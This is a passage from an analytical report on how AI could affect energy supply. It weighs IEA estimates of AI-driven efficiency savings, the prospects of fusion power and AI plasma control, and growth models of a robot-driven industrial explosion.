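- There is no rebound effect.

On this basis, Spencer and Singh estimate the saving at 13.5 EJ a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's current final energy consumption.

| Sector | Saving in 2035 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy industry (steel, cement, chemicals and similar) | about 3 EJ | 2–6% per plant |
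| Other industry | 5.2 EJ | about 8% of the sector's energy |
| Buildings | just over 1 EJ | 5% of electricity for heating and cooling |
| Transport | about 4 EJ (the remainder) | Better routes, driving and scheduling |

The IEA also estimates that these applications would cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes of CO₂ in 2035, roughly 4% of the energy sector's total. That is four times the 350 million tonnes the agency now expects from data centres that year. However, electricity savings in light industry and buildings come to about 1,000 TWh, less than the 1,193 TWh that data centres use in 2035 in the IEA's Base Case.

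Some published totals are much higher than the IEA's. *AI and the Net-Zero Journey* (2025), a review by researchers at Shell, cites estimates that AI could cut the world's greenhouse gas emissions by 4–16% by 2030. The IEA's estimate is at the bottom of this range, even though it is for 2035 and assumes that many of the barriers are removed.

### How well do the cases support the total?

The figures for heavy industry are the easiest to check. Industry uses 39% of the world's final energy, and heavy industry uses more than two-thirds of that, or about 120 EJ. To save 3 EJ at 4% per plant, the middle of the IEA's range, companies would need to adopt AI in plants that use over 60% of this energy. The best-documented savings are smaller, at 3% in a steel plant in Luxembourg and 2.2% in a cement plant in Czechia. If every plant matched the Czech one, heavy industry would save only about 2.6 EJ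 at today's level of energy use.

Light industry contributes most to the total, but its estimate is harder to support. The IEA says it also based this estimate on existing cases, but the plant results it describes alongside the industry estimate come from steel, cement and paper. Many smaller firms also have few sensors or automatic controls and must install them before they can use AI. The savings attributed to AI in a before-and-after comparison then include savings that conventional controls could have made.

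Companies also have little reason to publicise projects that failed. *Real-World Impact of AI in Energy*, a casebook that India's Ministry of Power prepared with the IEA, focuses on deployments that "demonstrate outcomes". This is a sensible way to show what is possible, but it makes the casebook a poor guide to the average result. In the California trial, the effect nearly vanished once the researchers stopped relying on volunteers, which suggests how far selected results can differ from the average.

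The IEA's estimate that AI could make more than 400 GW of building demand flexible by 2035 depends just as much on take-up. One of the largest existing programmes manages heating and cooling in 250,000 European buildings and provides 2 GW of flexible demand. At the same capacity per building, reaching 400 GW would take 50 million buildings, and most of their owners have not yet agreed to let software adjust their heating.

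Some of the benefits the IEA counts don't reduce energy use or emissions. It estimates that AI could save power companies up to $110 billion a year, but about a third of this comes from running plants for four more years, including 170 GW of coal plants. The operations and maintenance part of the estimate also seems to contain an arithmetic error. The IEA assumes savings of 5% on fixed costs, which make up 80% of the total, and 10% on the other 20%. This gives an overall saving of 6%, not the "up to 10%" in the report.

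The savings could still be real despite these weaknesses. Energy is a large cost for steel and cement makers, and the Luxembourg project should pay for itself in under two years. But if companies adopted AI at half as many sites as the IEA assumes, and each site saved half as much, the total saving would fall from 1.4 billion tonnes to 350 million, the same as the projected emissions of data centres. Rebound would reduce the saving further.

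### Why adoption is slow

In its 2025 report, the IEA wrote that there was "currently no momentum" to ensure widespread adoption, and that the effect on emissions could be marginal even in 2035. A year later, Spencer and Singh found that use was increasing but that most successes were still individual cases. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* contrasts this limited deployment with the 50% growth in electricity use at AI-focused data centres in 2025. The contrast is probably right, though it compares a measured growth rate with a general judgement about adoption.

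Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle to using AI was a lack of digital skills. Between 2018 and 2024, AI specialists made up a 40% smaller share of the workforce in utilities, oil, gas and mining than in industries such as finance and technology. Access to data is another problem. Only 10% of the world's electricity consumption falls under policies that open up electricity data, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Companies also worry about cybersecurity, and much of their equipment is not connected to a network. Smart meters make up 43% of electricity meters but only 10–15% of gas meters.

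Regulation can discourage adoption even where the technology works. Many utilities earn an approved return on their investment in equipment, so a new power line may be more profitable than software that makes it unnecessary. Grid operators also have to explain their decisions after an incident, which is difficult if an AI system made the decision and they cannot tell why. In the IEA's survey of operators from 13 countries, nearly 70% used AI for maintenance and related planning, but only 23% used it to run the grid in real time.

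### What the evidence says about more capable AI

Most of these results come from small, specialised systems. Spencer and Singh note that many commercial products in the energy sector still use older machine-learning methods, which need far less computing than a leading language model. The measured savings therefore indicate what today's tools can do. A much more capable AI might not save much more energy in the same furnace, since better control can remove only the waste that poor control causes. It might instead design a different process. The IEA's estimate of 13.5 EJ deliberately excludes that possibility, and it is neither a minimum nor a maximum for an economy with AGI.

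AGI could remove some of the barriers to using AI in the energy system. It could largely solve the shortage of digital skills, because it could write the control software, clean up the data and explain the results to staff. It could also do more of the engineering and paperwork behind a new power plant. Researchers in the United States are already training AI on over 28,000 documents from environmental reviews to help speed up permits. Greater intelligence alone would not remove other barriers, because sensors would still have to be installed, regulators would still have to change how they pay utilities, and companies would still need the right to control people's cars.

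The battery and grid-connection cases suggest that AI can shorten some intellectual tasks from years or months to days. The time needed for building and testing then matters more, and AI could shorten it only through machines that do physical work. There is little evidence of this so far. Companies installed about 550,000 industrial robots in 2024, and yearly installations have stayed fairly steady despite a surge of investment in robotics start-ups. Spencer and Singh report that humanoid robots for industry cost at least $100,000 and that some multi-purpose robots run for only one or two hours on a charge. To work a full human shift without swapping batteries, such robots would need batteries that store about twice as much energy for their size or weight, which would take around ten years at the current rate of improvement.

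## Fusion: experiments, cost studies and what AI adds

Better control of existing equipment saves a few per cent of the energy it uses. People who expect far more from advanced AI often mention fusion, because some of its remaining problems involve very hard physics.

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. Nearly all the leading experiments use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. At several thousand degrees these start to become a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons, but the nuclei fuse at a useful rate only at around 100 million °C. Each fusion of deuterium and tritium produces helium and a fast neutron that carries 80% of the energy. The Lawson criterion sets a minimum for the product of the plasma's temperature, its density and how long it holds its heat. A tokamak, the most developed type of machine, holds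 a thin plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field for seconds or longer. Laser fusion instead crushes a fuel pellet to very high density for a tiny fraction of a second.

### Three thresholds

Companies and journalists use "net energy" for quite different achievements.

| Threshold | Ratio that must exceed 1 | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific | Fusion energy ÷ energy put into the fuel (Q) | About 4 with lasers (2025); 0.33 in a tokamak's record-energy shot (2023) |
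| Engineering | Electricity out of the plant ÷ electricity in | About 1/80 and 1/70 for the same two experiments, if their output had become electricity |
| Economic | Money earned ÷ money spent | No plant exists |

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, is the only machine past the first threshold. In April 2025 it produced 8.6 megajoules (MJ) of fusion energy from about 2.1 MJ of laser light, but the laser used around 400 MJ of electricity. The Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), by John Holdren, a physicist and former White House science adviser, compares fusion output with electricity use. The tokamak in the table is the Joint European Torus (JET) in England, which produced 11.6 MW of fusion power for six seconds while drawing about 500 MW from the grid.

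For a machine that runs continuously, a rough condition for the second threshold is:

heating efficiency × generating efficiency × (Q + 1) > 1

If the heaters deliver half of their electricity to the plasma and the turbines convert 40% of the heat, Q must exceed 4 for the plant to power its own heaters. Magnets, pumps and cooling also need power, and the plant must have plenty left to sell, so a practical Q is several times higher. NIF's laser turns only about 0.5% of its electricity into light, which raises the required Q to nearly 500. Newer lasers are much more efficient, but NIF is even further from a working power plant in shot rate and pellet cost. It fires about two shots a day, whereas a power plant would need around ten a second. Its pellets cost around $10,000 each when Holdren last checked. Its best shot might have yielded 5 MJ (1.4 kWh) of electricity, worth about 11 cents at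 8 cents per kWh.

Dennis Whyte, Andrew Lo and colleagues call the third ratio "economic Q" in *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants* (2026). They calculate it from ten parameters, including power density, component durability and construction cost. A plant that is weak on one parameter has to make up for it on others. A cheap reactor wall saves no money if neutrons ruin it within a year. According to MIT News' *MIT researchers tackle the economic realities of fusion power* (2026), Whyte co-founded Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a leading fusion company, and he and Lo co-founded a firm that advises on fusion investment. The framework is still useful because it applies to any type of machine and shows which assumptions a company's cost claims depend on.

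### Where the main projects stand

| Project | Earlier target | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) | Net fusion energy by 2025 | First plasma due in 2027 |
| Polaris (Helion) | Net electricity as soon as 2024 | "Demonstrating electricity from fusion" |
| Orion, 50 MW plant (Helion) | Electricity for Microsoft in 2028 | "Initial operations" in 2028, full power by the end of 2030 |

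SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, will probably be the next machine to pass the first threshold. In August 2026 the company's chief executive described it as "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). The company makes its case in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). Its engineers designed SPARC for a Q above 10, so the machine could perform far worse than planned and still exceed 1. Outside reviewers had mainly doubted whether the company could build the powerful superconducting magnets, and it has now tested 13 of the main ones. First plasma will be a low-power trial, and the demanding shots will come later. SPARC will not generate electricity, but the company hopes to open its first power plant, in Virginia, in the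 2030s.

Helion, a company near Seattle backed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, wants to generate electricity without steam turbines. Its machines merge two rings of plasma and compress them with magnets. As the plasma expands, it pushes back on the magnetic field and drives a current in the coils. In February 2026 Helion announced that its Polaris machine had fused deuterium and tritium and reached 150 million °C, but temperature alone does not show that the machine produced more energy than it used.

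*Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that Helion's website no longer promises "net electricity" from Polaris, a term the company says was poorly defined. The new goal is to turn some fusion energy into electricity, which is much easier because a machine can do that while consuming far more energy than it produces. Helion's public affairs director also said that Orion would "in no universe" reach its full 50 MW in 2028. The Microsoft contract requires the plant to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of that year, which may not mean supplying power. *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (Heatmap News, 2026) gives a target of full power by the end of 2030. Even then, Orion would supply a sixth of the power that xAI's Colossus data centre needed in early 2025.

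Two physicists have published more basic objections. Timothée Nicolas calculates that a machine like Polaris would probably not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses, and told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem wrong "by orders of magnitude". Hot electrons radiate energy away, so Helion's design requires the nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Karl Lackner doubts that they can. Helion replies that it recovers energy more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and that each pulse ends before the nuclei cool. Helion could settle much of the dispute by publishing a full energy balance for Polaris, but it shares less about its research than its competitors do.

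### AI control of plasmas

A tokamak plasma can drift into the wall within milliseconds, so software must constantly adjust the magnets. Engineers used to design separate controllers for position, shape and current, and had to redo much of the work for each new configuration. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss university EPFL replaced them with a single controller on a Swiss tokamak, according to Physics World's *AI keeps fusion plasma in check*. They trained it in a simulator using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward.

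In a 2024 experiment on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, a learned controller could predict a tearing mode up to 300 milliseconds ahead and steer the plasma away from it, according to Freethink's *AI solves huge problem holding back fusion power*. Tearing modes are instabilities in which the magnetic field breaks and reconnects and the plasma loses heat. Conventional controllers respond once a tearing mode has started.

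| Machine | What the AI did | Time span | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCV, Switzerland (2022) | Set the magnet coils directly | Shots of a few seconds | One controller held several plasma shapes |
| DIII-D, United States (2024) | Avoided tearing modes | Warning of up to 300 ms | Acted before the instability formed |
| DIII-D (2025–26) | Combined several predictors and controllers | 20 ms cycle; warning of about 200 ms | Controlled all six microwave heaters |
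| EAST, China (2026) | Raised the plasma's current and shaped it, in simulation only | 1.2 s | Completed 58% of 1,024 test scenarios |

The third row refers to PACMAN, which *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) presents as a common framework for tools that researchers had built separately. Every 20 milliseconds, it reads the instruments, runs the models and sends commands within limits that the user sets. Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) reports that it predicted tearing modes, adjusted the plasma's density and rotation, and controlled waves driven by fast particles. Kim's *AI-Driven Advances Toward Intelligent Tokamak Operation* (2026) reports that on DIII-D and the South Korean tokamak KSTAR, AI has also helped to control energy bursts from the plasma's edge that could damage a larger machine.

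The EAST result concerns experiment planning, in which physicists repeatedly propose a sequence of settings, simulate it, and retune the controller when the plasma is lost. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) describes one controller trained for a whole family of scenarios, so that a physicist specifies only the desired current, density and shape. The controller's reward depends mostly on the target it misses by the most, which stops it from sacrificing one target for another. It held the plasma to the end in about 73% of runs at lower currents but only 28% at the highest. Adishchev and colleagues think many of the high-current targets may be unreachable without extra heating.

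None of these results directly brings a machine closer to net electricity, because all four tokamaks run short shots without tritium. A power plant in the cost studies runs about 6,600 hours a year. Its operators could not tolerate frequent sudden losses of plasma, which can damage the machine, so early warning may be essential. Better control would also let designers use smaller safety margins and get more power from the same magnets.

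### Entry date, capital cost and learning rate

Long-run energy models usually describe fusion with an entry date, a capital cost and a learning rate. The model cannot build any fusion plants before the entry date. After that, it builds them if they cost less than the alternatives or meet a need the alternatives cannot. Capital cost determines most of the price of fusion electricity because the fuel costs almost nothing. The learning rate is the percentage by which the cost falls each time the total number of plants doubles.

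Experts disagree by two decades about when commercial fusion power will arrive. Helion's target implies about 2030, while acatech's *Can Nuclear Fusion Contribute to a Net-Zero Energy Supply?* (2023), from the German academies, gives 2045 at the earliest. Holdren would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050.

For capital cost, Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues (2026), in *Too cheap to meter?*, collected estimates from 56 studies. The average for magnetic fusion is $12,592 per kilowatt for the first plant and $6,086 for the tenth, in 2018 dollars. These are all projections, since nobody has built a fusion power plant. The usual formula for learning is:

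cost of plant *n* = cost of first plant × (1 − learning rate)^d

where d is the number of doublings needed to reach *n*. Ten plants take 3.3 doublings, so the two averages imply a learning rate of about 20%.

That appears much too optimistic. In *Nature Energy*, Lingxi Tang and colleagues at ETH Zurich estimate 2% to 8%, whereas earlier studies assumed 8% to 20%, according to Live in the Future's *Fusion Power Needs 34 Capacity Doublings to Halve Its Cost*. Böhnlein and colleagues attribute the 8–20% range to Tang, apparently by mistake. Historical rates for fission plants range from 2% to 15%, and in some countries costs rose as companies built more plants.

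Suppose the first plant costs $12,600 per kilowatt. With 7% interest, six years of construction, a 30-year life and output averaging 75% of capacity, each $1,000 of that cost adds about $15 to the cost of a megawatt-hour. Operation and maintenance add about another $30.

| Cost of electricity per MWh | 2% learning | 8% learning | 20% learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st plant | $220 | $220 | $220 |
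| 10th plant | $205 | $175 | $120 |
| 100th plant | $195 | $140 | $75 |
| 1,000th plant | $185 | $110 | $50 |

According to Lindley, Roulstone and colleagues in *Can Fusion Energy be cost-competitive and commercially viable?*, fusion must cost about $80 to $100 per megawatt-hour at 2020 prices to compete after 2040. In the paper's example, the cost falls to $100 after 22 plants if the learning rate is 20%, meaning that each doubling of the number of plants built cuts the cost by 20%. At 8%, it takes about 3,800 plants of 1 GW, which would produce nearly as much electricity as the world uses now. At 2%, the cost would in practice never fall to $100.

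The starting cost matters just as much. If better design halved the capital cost of the first plant, fusion would reach $100 after about 12 plants at 8% learning. AI might therefore do more for fusion by simplifying the first reactor than by speeding up later improvements. Cheaper finance would also help. Böhnlein and colleagues find that cutting the interest rate from 7% to 5% or 3% lowers the cost of electricity by 19% to 38%. The low learning rates come from plants that people designed and built, so they might not apply to automated construction.

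Some buyers could afford the early prices. At $220 per megawatt-hour, electricity for an H100 chip would cost 33 cents an hour instead of 12, which raises the full cost of running the chip by about a fifth. An AI company might accept that if it had no other source of power, but it would choose gas, or solar power with batteries, wherever those were cheaper.

### Which steps can AI speed up?

AI can already do some of the necessary physics. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. It got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. The problems were well defined and had checkable answers. Choosing a reactor design involves vaguer questions, but it also involves thousands of calculations like these.

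| Step | How far more thinking could shorten it |
|---|---|
| Theory, simulation and reactor design | A great deal |
| Control software and experiment planning | A great deal |
| Building test machines | Somewhat, by avoiding mistakes and redesigns |
| Testing materials under neutrons | Little |
| Breeding tritium | Somewhat; the blanket still needs testing |
| Licensing | Somewhat, mainly the paperwork |

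Neutrons knock atoms out of place in a reactor's structure and make most metals radioactive. Engineers need to know how a wall behaves after years of neutron exposure. They can test samples faster with a more intense beam, but displaced atoms then have less time to settle back, so the results may not match what happens in a reactor. AI could suggest better alloys and predict how they will age, but a company would be unlikely to risk a multibillion-dollar plant on an untested prediction.

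Tritium is very rare in nature, so a plant has to make its own by letting neutrons strike lithium in a surrounding blanket. A plant with 1 GW of fusion power would burn about 56 kg of tritium a year, more than the world's civilian stock. AI can optimise the blanket's design in simulations, but engineers still have to show that a real one captures enough neutrons and releases the tritium quickly.

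Licensing may be less of an obstacle for fusion than for fission. American regulators treat fusion plants more like particle accelerators than nuclear reactors (Paleja, 2026, *US company gets approval to build the world’s first fusion power plant*). In June 2026 Helion received two state licences to construct Orion's generator building.

The strongest argument that AI could bring fusion much sooner is that it could reduce how many generations of machines are needed. If each generation takes six years to build and two to test, three in a row take 24 years. Simulations good enough to make one generation unnecessary would save eight years, probably far more than faster design work alone. Investors could also save time by paying for several designs at once.

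Such simulations would have to be accurate under conditions that nobody has measured, such as those in a tokamak plasma that fusion itself keeps hot for hours. Tearing modes "remain fiendishly hard to predict with physics models", a co-author of a 2026 review told AIP. Programs that learn from data do better, but their data come from today's machines. SPARC's results should therefore make AI much more useful to designers. Commercial plants in the late 2030s seem plausible if SPARC performs well and AI removes most of the delays in design. It does not seem plausible that fusion will supply a large share of the world's electricity by then, unless construction also becomes much faster.

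### Why fusion could grow more slowly than solar

Fusion plants tend to be large because a plant uses part of its own output. According to Foster, Lux and colleagues at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the electricity left to sell grows faster than the cost as a plant gets larger. This benefit shrinks at larger sizes, and bigger plants are more complicated and need more money upfront. Smaller reactors would allow more factory production, but their electricity would cost more at first.

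The size of fusion plants also slows learning. A solar manufacturer makes millions of panels a year and can change its process within months. A company that takes six years to build a fusion plant has to wait that long for its first operating results. Going from one plant to 1,000 takes ten doublings, or about 60 years if each doubling must finish before the next begins. Companies could start many plants sooner, but they would then repeat early mistakes in all of them. Solar also has a head start, as the panels installed in 2024 produce about as much electricity in a year as 120 fusion plants of 1 GW would.

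Large plants can still spread quickly once the design is settled. France connected around 40 fission reactors to its grid in the 1980s. If the whole world built reactors at the same rate relative to the size of its economy, it would add roughly a hundred a year. But France was building a proven type of reactor and already had suppliers and trained crews. Helion's 50 MW machines could in principle be built on a production line and improve faster than large tokamaks, but their physics is less well established.

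## Growth models in which automated industry builds its own power supply

A country that wanted to build power plants much faster than France did would need many more trained workers, who can't be manufactured as machines can. If machines could do all the work, this limit would disappear, because they could build more machines and the power plants to run them. Energy supply could then grow as fast as industry. Some authors expect such an economy to double every year or two, and call this growth an industrial explosion.

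In *Climbing the Energy Ladder* (2025), Lemoine, an economist at the University of Arizona, models which energy sources could sustain this kind of growth. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses a model and official data on American industry to estimate how fast that growth could be.

### Why the type of energy source matters

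Lemoine starts from a standard growth model, in which people invest part of what they produce in capital such as machines and buildings, and adds energy as a third input next to labour and capital. The results depend on what it takes to produce more energy.

| Energy source | What more energy requires | Output per person in the long run, without new technology |
|---|---|---|
| Biomass | More labour and capital on the same land | Falls as the population grows |
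| Coal | New mines, and labour and machines to work them | Constant |
| Oil and gas | New wells, which then flow by themselves | Constant, or falling |
| Solar panels made with labour, capital and energy | New panels, which then run by themselves | Constant, falling or growing |
| Solar panels made by robots | New panels and robots, both made with robots and energy | Growing, if panels and robots are productive enough |

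Relying on biomass for energy holds growth back because the supply of land is fixed. If the land that supplies energy accounts for a quarter of the value of output and the population grows by 1% a year, productivity has to rise by 0.25% a year to keep output per person steady. With coal, a growing workforce can open more mines and dig more from each, so energy keeps up with population and even slow technical progress makes people richer. But coal can't raise output per person by itself, because each added machine raises output by less when the number of workers per person stays the same.

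Wells and solar panels produce a set amount of energy no matter how many people maintain them. An economy that runs short of energy has to build more of them, which takes energy. In Lemoine's model, a solar economy shrinks if labour and machines are poor substitutes for energy in making panels and each unit of energy spent on panels returns too little energy. Building enough panels to keep output per person constant would then take more energy than the whole economy produces.

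Researchers usually describe this yield by energy return on energy invested (EROI), the energy a system produces over its life divided by the energy spent to obtain it. Lemoine defines it for a whole economy over a short period:

EROI = (energy invested + growth in energy supply) ÷ energy invested

An economy that produces 100 units of energy, invests 10 of them in new supply and expands its supply by 1 unit a year has an EROI of 1.1. If the population grows by 1% a year, energy per person can hold steady only if EROI is above 1.01. At exactly 1.01, the economy would have to invest all its energy in new supply to keep pace.

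The two definitions give very different numbers, and Lemoine's simulations seem to use an estimate based on one in a model that assumes the other. They set the EROI of solar power at 7.75, an average of published estimates. With 1% growth, the model economy then invests only 0.15% of its energy in new panels. If 7.75 is a lifetime ratio, as such estimates usually are, just keeping the fleet of panels at a constant size would take about 13%. The simulated panels are therefore probably far too productive. The conditions for growth and decline don't depend on the 7.75 figure.

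### Robots that build panels and more robots

In the last version of the model, robots and energy make both panels and robots. Lasting growth then requires only that panels and robots be productive enough. If robots and energy matter equally in making both products, Lemoine's condition simplifies to:

*p* × *r* > 4 × (*d* + *u*) × (*d* + *v*)

Here *p* is the productivity of panels, which combines how much energy a panel produces with how easily robots can make one, and *r* is the productivity of robots at making robots. The symbols *u* and *v* are the shares of panels and robots that wear out each year, and *d* is the rate at which people discount the future. To satisfy the formula, the numbers of panels and robots would have to grow faster than *d* if all their output went into making more of both. Lemoine sets *d* at 1.5% a year, so a system that could double in less than about 45 years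 would satisfy it.

This growth has no limit in the model, since Lemoine treats good sites for panels as practically unlimited, but it may be slow. People still produce the final goods, and energy makes up only 5% of production costs, compared with 70% for labour. With those values, output per person grows at one-fifteenth the rate of energy per person. If energy per person doubled every year, output per person would grow by only about 5% a year. An industrial explosion therefore requires machines to take over nearly all production as well as the energy supply.

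### From a table of purchases to a growth rate

Binder assumes that AGI makes this possible and asks how fast the automated economy could grow with existing technology. The calculation starts from an input-output table, the official account of what each industry buys from every other. Aluminium smelting, for instance, buys electricity, ore and machining. The most recent detailed American table covers about 400 industries in 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

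Binder then removes the human workers and adds the robots and computers that would replace them. For each industry, the following must hold:

output = goods used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital in use

The calculation leaves out household consumption because it first assumes that the economy reinvests everything. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the mix of industries that grows fastest when all of them grow at the same rate. That rate is the economy's maximum growth rate.

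An imaginary economy with two industries shows how this works. It has 150 machines, of which 50 are tools and 100 are generators. Each tool makes two machines a year, and each generator produces 10 MWh a year. Making a machine takes 10 MWh.

1. The 50 tools make 100 machines a year, which takes 1,000 MWh.
2. The 100 generators produce exactly 1,000 MWh.
3. A tenth of the 150 machines wear out each year, so 15 of the new machines replace them and 85 are left.
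4. The economy grows by 85 ÷ 150, or 57% a year.

New machines have to keep the ratio of two generators to each tool, or else some tools would have no power or some electricity would go unused. If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate.

| Variant | Machines needed to make 100 a year | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
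| As described, with free workers | 150 | 57% | 1.2 |
| Every machine also needs a robot that costs a tenth of a machine | 165 | 51% | 1.4 |
| People consume half of the machines made | 150 | 23% | 3.0 |
| Each generator produces half as much | 250 | 30% | 2.3 |
| Electricity is free | 50 | 190% | 0.4 |

Generators matter a lot here because they make up most of the capital. Robots are cheap compared with the machines they operate, so they matter little.

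### What the American data give

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of the technical series behind Binder's article, applies this method to 398 industries. It assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and works nearly around the clock, replacing about four people, and that each worker-equivalent needs 10¹⁵ operations per second while working. The table below shows how the doubling time changes as the paper adds complications one by one.

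| Added step | Doubling time at present working hours (years) | Around the clock, with downtime for maintenance (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The last row uses a standard economic model of saving. In the later article, Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output.

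Binder also writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computers would make no significant difference, but in the detailed figures such a rise lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years when factories run around the clock. Industrial robots now cost at least $100,000, and the computing power needed to do one worker's job could be a hundred times higher than assumed. Growth would still be very fast by historical standards, but the cost of replacing people matters more than Binder suggests.

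Some critics object that the data are old. The tables describe factories designed for human workers, and Binder expects better methods to speed up growth. Later parts of the series remove offices, staff vehicles and personnel departments, make equipment cheaper and less durable, and bring back older methods that used more labour and less capital. Together these changes shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. This estimate is less certain than the original because it combines production methods, some from as early as 1947, that have never been used together.

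The old data could also hide a bottleneck, because the tables put the most advanced chips in the same industry as ordinary ones, so a shortage of chipmaking equipment would not show up. According to the series, chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and companies can make up for long lead times by starting more factories at once. This is convincing for an economy already growing steadily, but less so for the first few years, since a new memory factory takes about two years to build and memory for AI chips is already scarce.

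### Construction delays and permits

Delays matter more in a fast-growing economy. If the economy grows at 0.8 a year, capital tied up in a building site for two years could have grown fivefold elsewhere. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The six-month wait corresponds to about a year of construction, because companies buy materials gradually during the work. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so a year is slower than the best current practice. With a wait of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the doubling time is still about 1.5 years.

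Waiting times in the IEA's survey were longer, such as five years for a gas turbine. Most of that time is presumably a queue, which more factories would shorten. But if all capital had to wait five years, a rough calculation with a single industry suggests that growth would fall from 0.79 a year to 0.24, which means doubling every 2.9 years. That is much slower than doubling every year, but still far faster than today's growth.

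Permits could cause delays of this length. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, an interview with Binder, advertises annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". The tables include companies' costs of complying with 2017 regulations, but a one-year construction period leaves little time for permits or a grid connection. Binder accepts that regulation would slow deployment but doubts that it could stop it, because a country or state that banned the robots would lose business to its neighbours.

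### Electricity as the slowest part

The fastest results assume that industry keeps burning fossil fuels. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. With factories running around the clock and no construction delays, the maximum growth rate falls from 0.79 a year to 0.50 (a doubling time of 1.4 years) if nuclear plants replace fossil fuels, and to 0.45 (1.5 years) if solar panels with four hours of battery storage do. For an economy that replaces fossil fuels, Binder gives doubling times "closer to two years than one".

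Four hours of storage isn't enough to run factories through the night on solar power, as Binder has since acknowledged. More batteries would slow growth further. Factories could instead shut down at night, but then the economy would need more of them for the same output.

A later part of the series compares industries by payback time, which is how long an industry takes to produce enough of its own product to replace the capital behind it, including everything its suppliers use. In the two-industry example, a generator takes 10 MWh to make and produces 10 MWh a year, so electricity has a payback time of one year. No economy can grow faster than 1 divided by the payback time of any industry it depends on.

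| Industry | Payback with present energy sources (years) | Payback with solar electricity (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 0.08 | 1.57 |
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Machine tools | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Iron and steel | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Computing | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| **Maximum growth rate of the whole economy** | **1.15 a year** | **0.48 a year** |

The growth rate with present energy sources is higher than 0.79 because this calculation leaves out offices and other capital that only human workers need.

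Solar electricity has a payback time of 1.57 years, about twenty times that of the next slowest industry. A gas plant takes relatively little energy to build and then burns fuel for decades, whereas nearly all the energy that goes into a solar panel is needed before it produces anything. Solar's payback time alone would limit growth to 0.64 a year, and the other industries lower the limit to 0.48.

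If energy were free, the maximum growth rate would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year. That is only 30% faster than with present energy sources, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth, but it is three times the solar economy's rate. Solar equipment designed to take less time to generate the energy used to make it could therefore help such an economy more than better robots.

Estimates of the energy payback time vary, which changes the maximum growth rate. Lemoine takes a lifetime EROI of 7.75 from the literature. If solar panels with that EROI last 25 years, they take 3.2 years to return the energy invested in them. An economy running on them could grow by at most 31% a year, doubling no faster than every 2.2 years. Some of the variation between estimates may come from what they count, such as whether they include storage.

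### The first doublings

The American economy produces too few machines and metals, and too many consumer goods and services, to start growing at the maximum rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares today's mix with the one that grows fastest:

| Industry | Share of output today | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
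| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |

To estimate how long the change would take, Binder uses a simpler table with 71 industries. The model sets the order in which industries expand, while keeping consumption at or above today's level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity generation takes about four years to double because it is a large industry that needs a lot of capital. It doubles again in two years because by then the economy makes far more of the equipment that power plants need.

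The four-year doubling time depends on how much people save and how long construction takes. With no delays and no growth in consumption, the first doubling takes 2.4 years. If the economy saves 30% of its output and new capital takes a year to start work, the first doubling takes almost seven years. In the United States, doubling electricity supply in four years would mean adding an average of 1,000 TWh a year, about fourteen times the 2025 increase in electricity consumption by all the world's data centres. The four years begin only once AI and robots can do all the necessary work.

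Growth could speed up before then. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, and Davidson and Hadshar argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the number of factories and robots doubles about once a year. In the third, machines built at the scale of molecules copy themselves in days or weeks.

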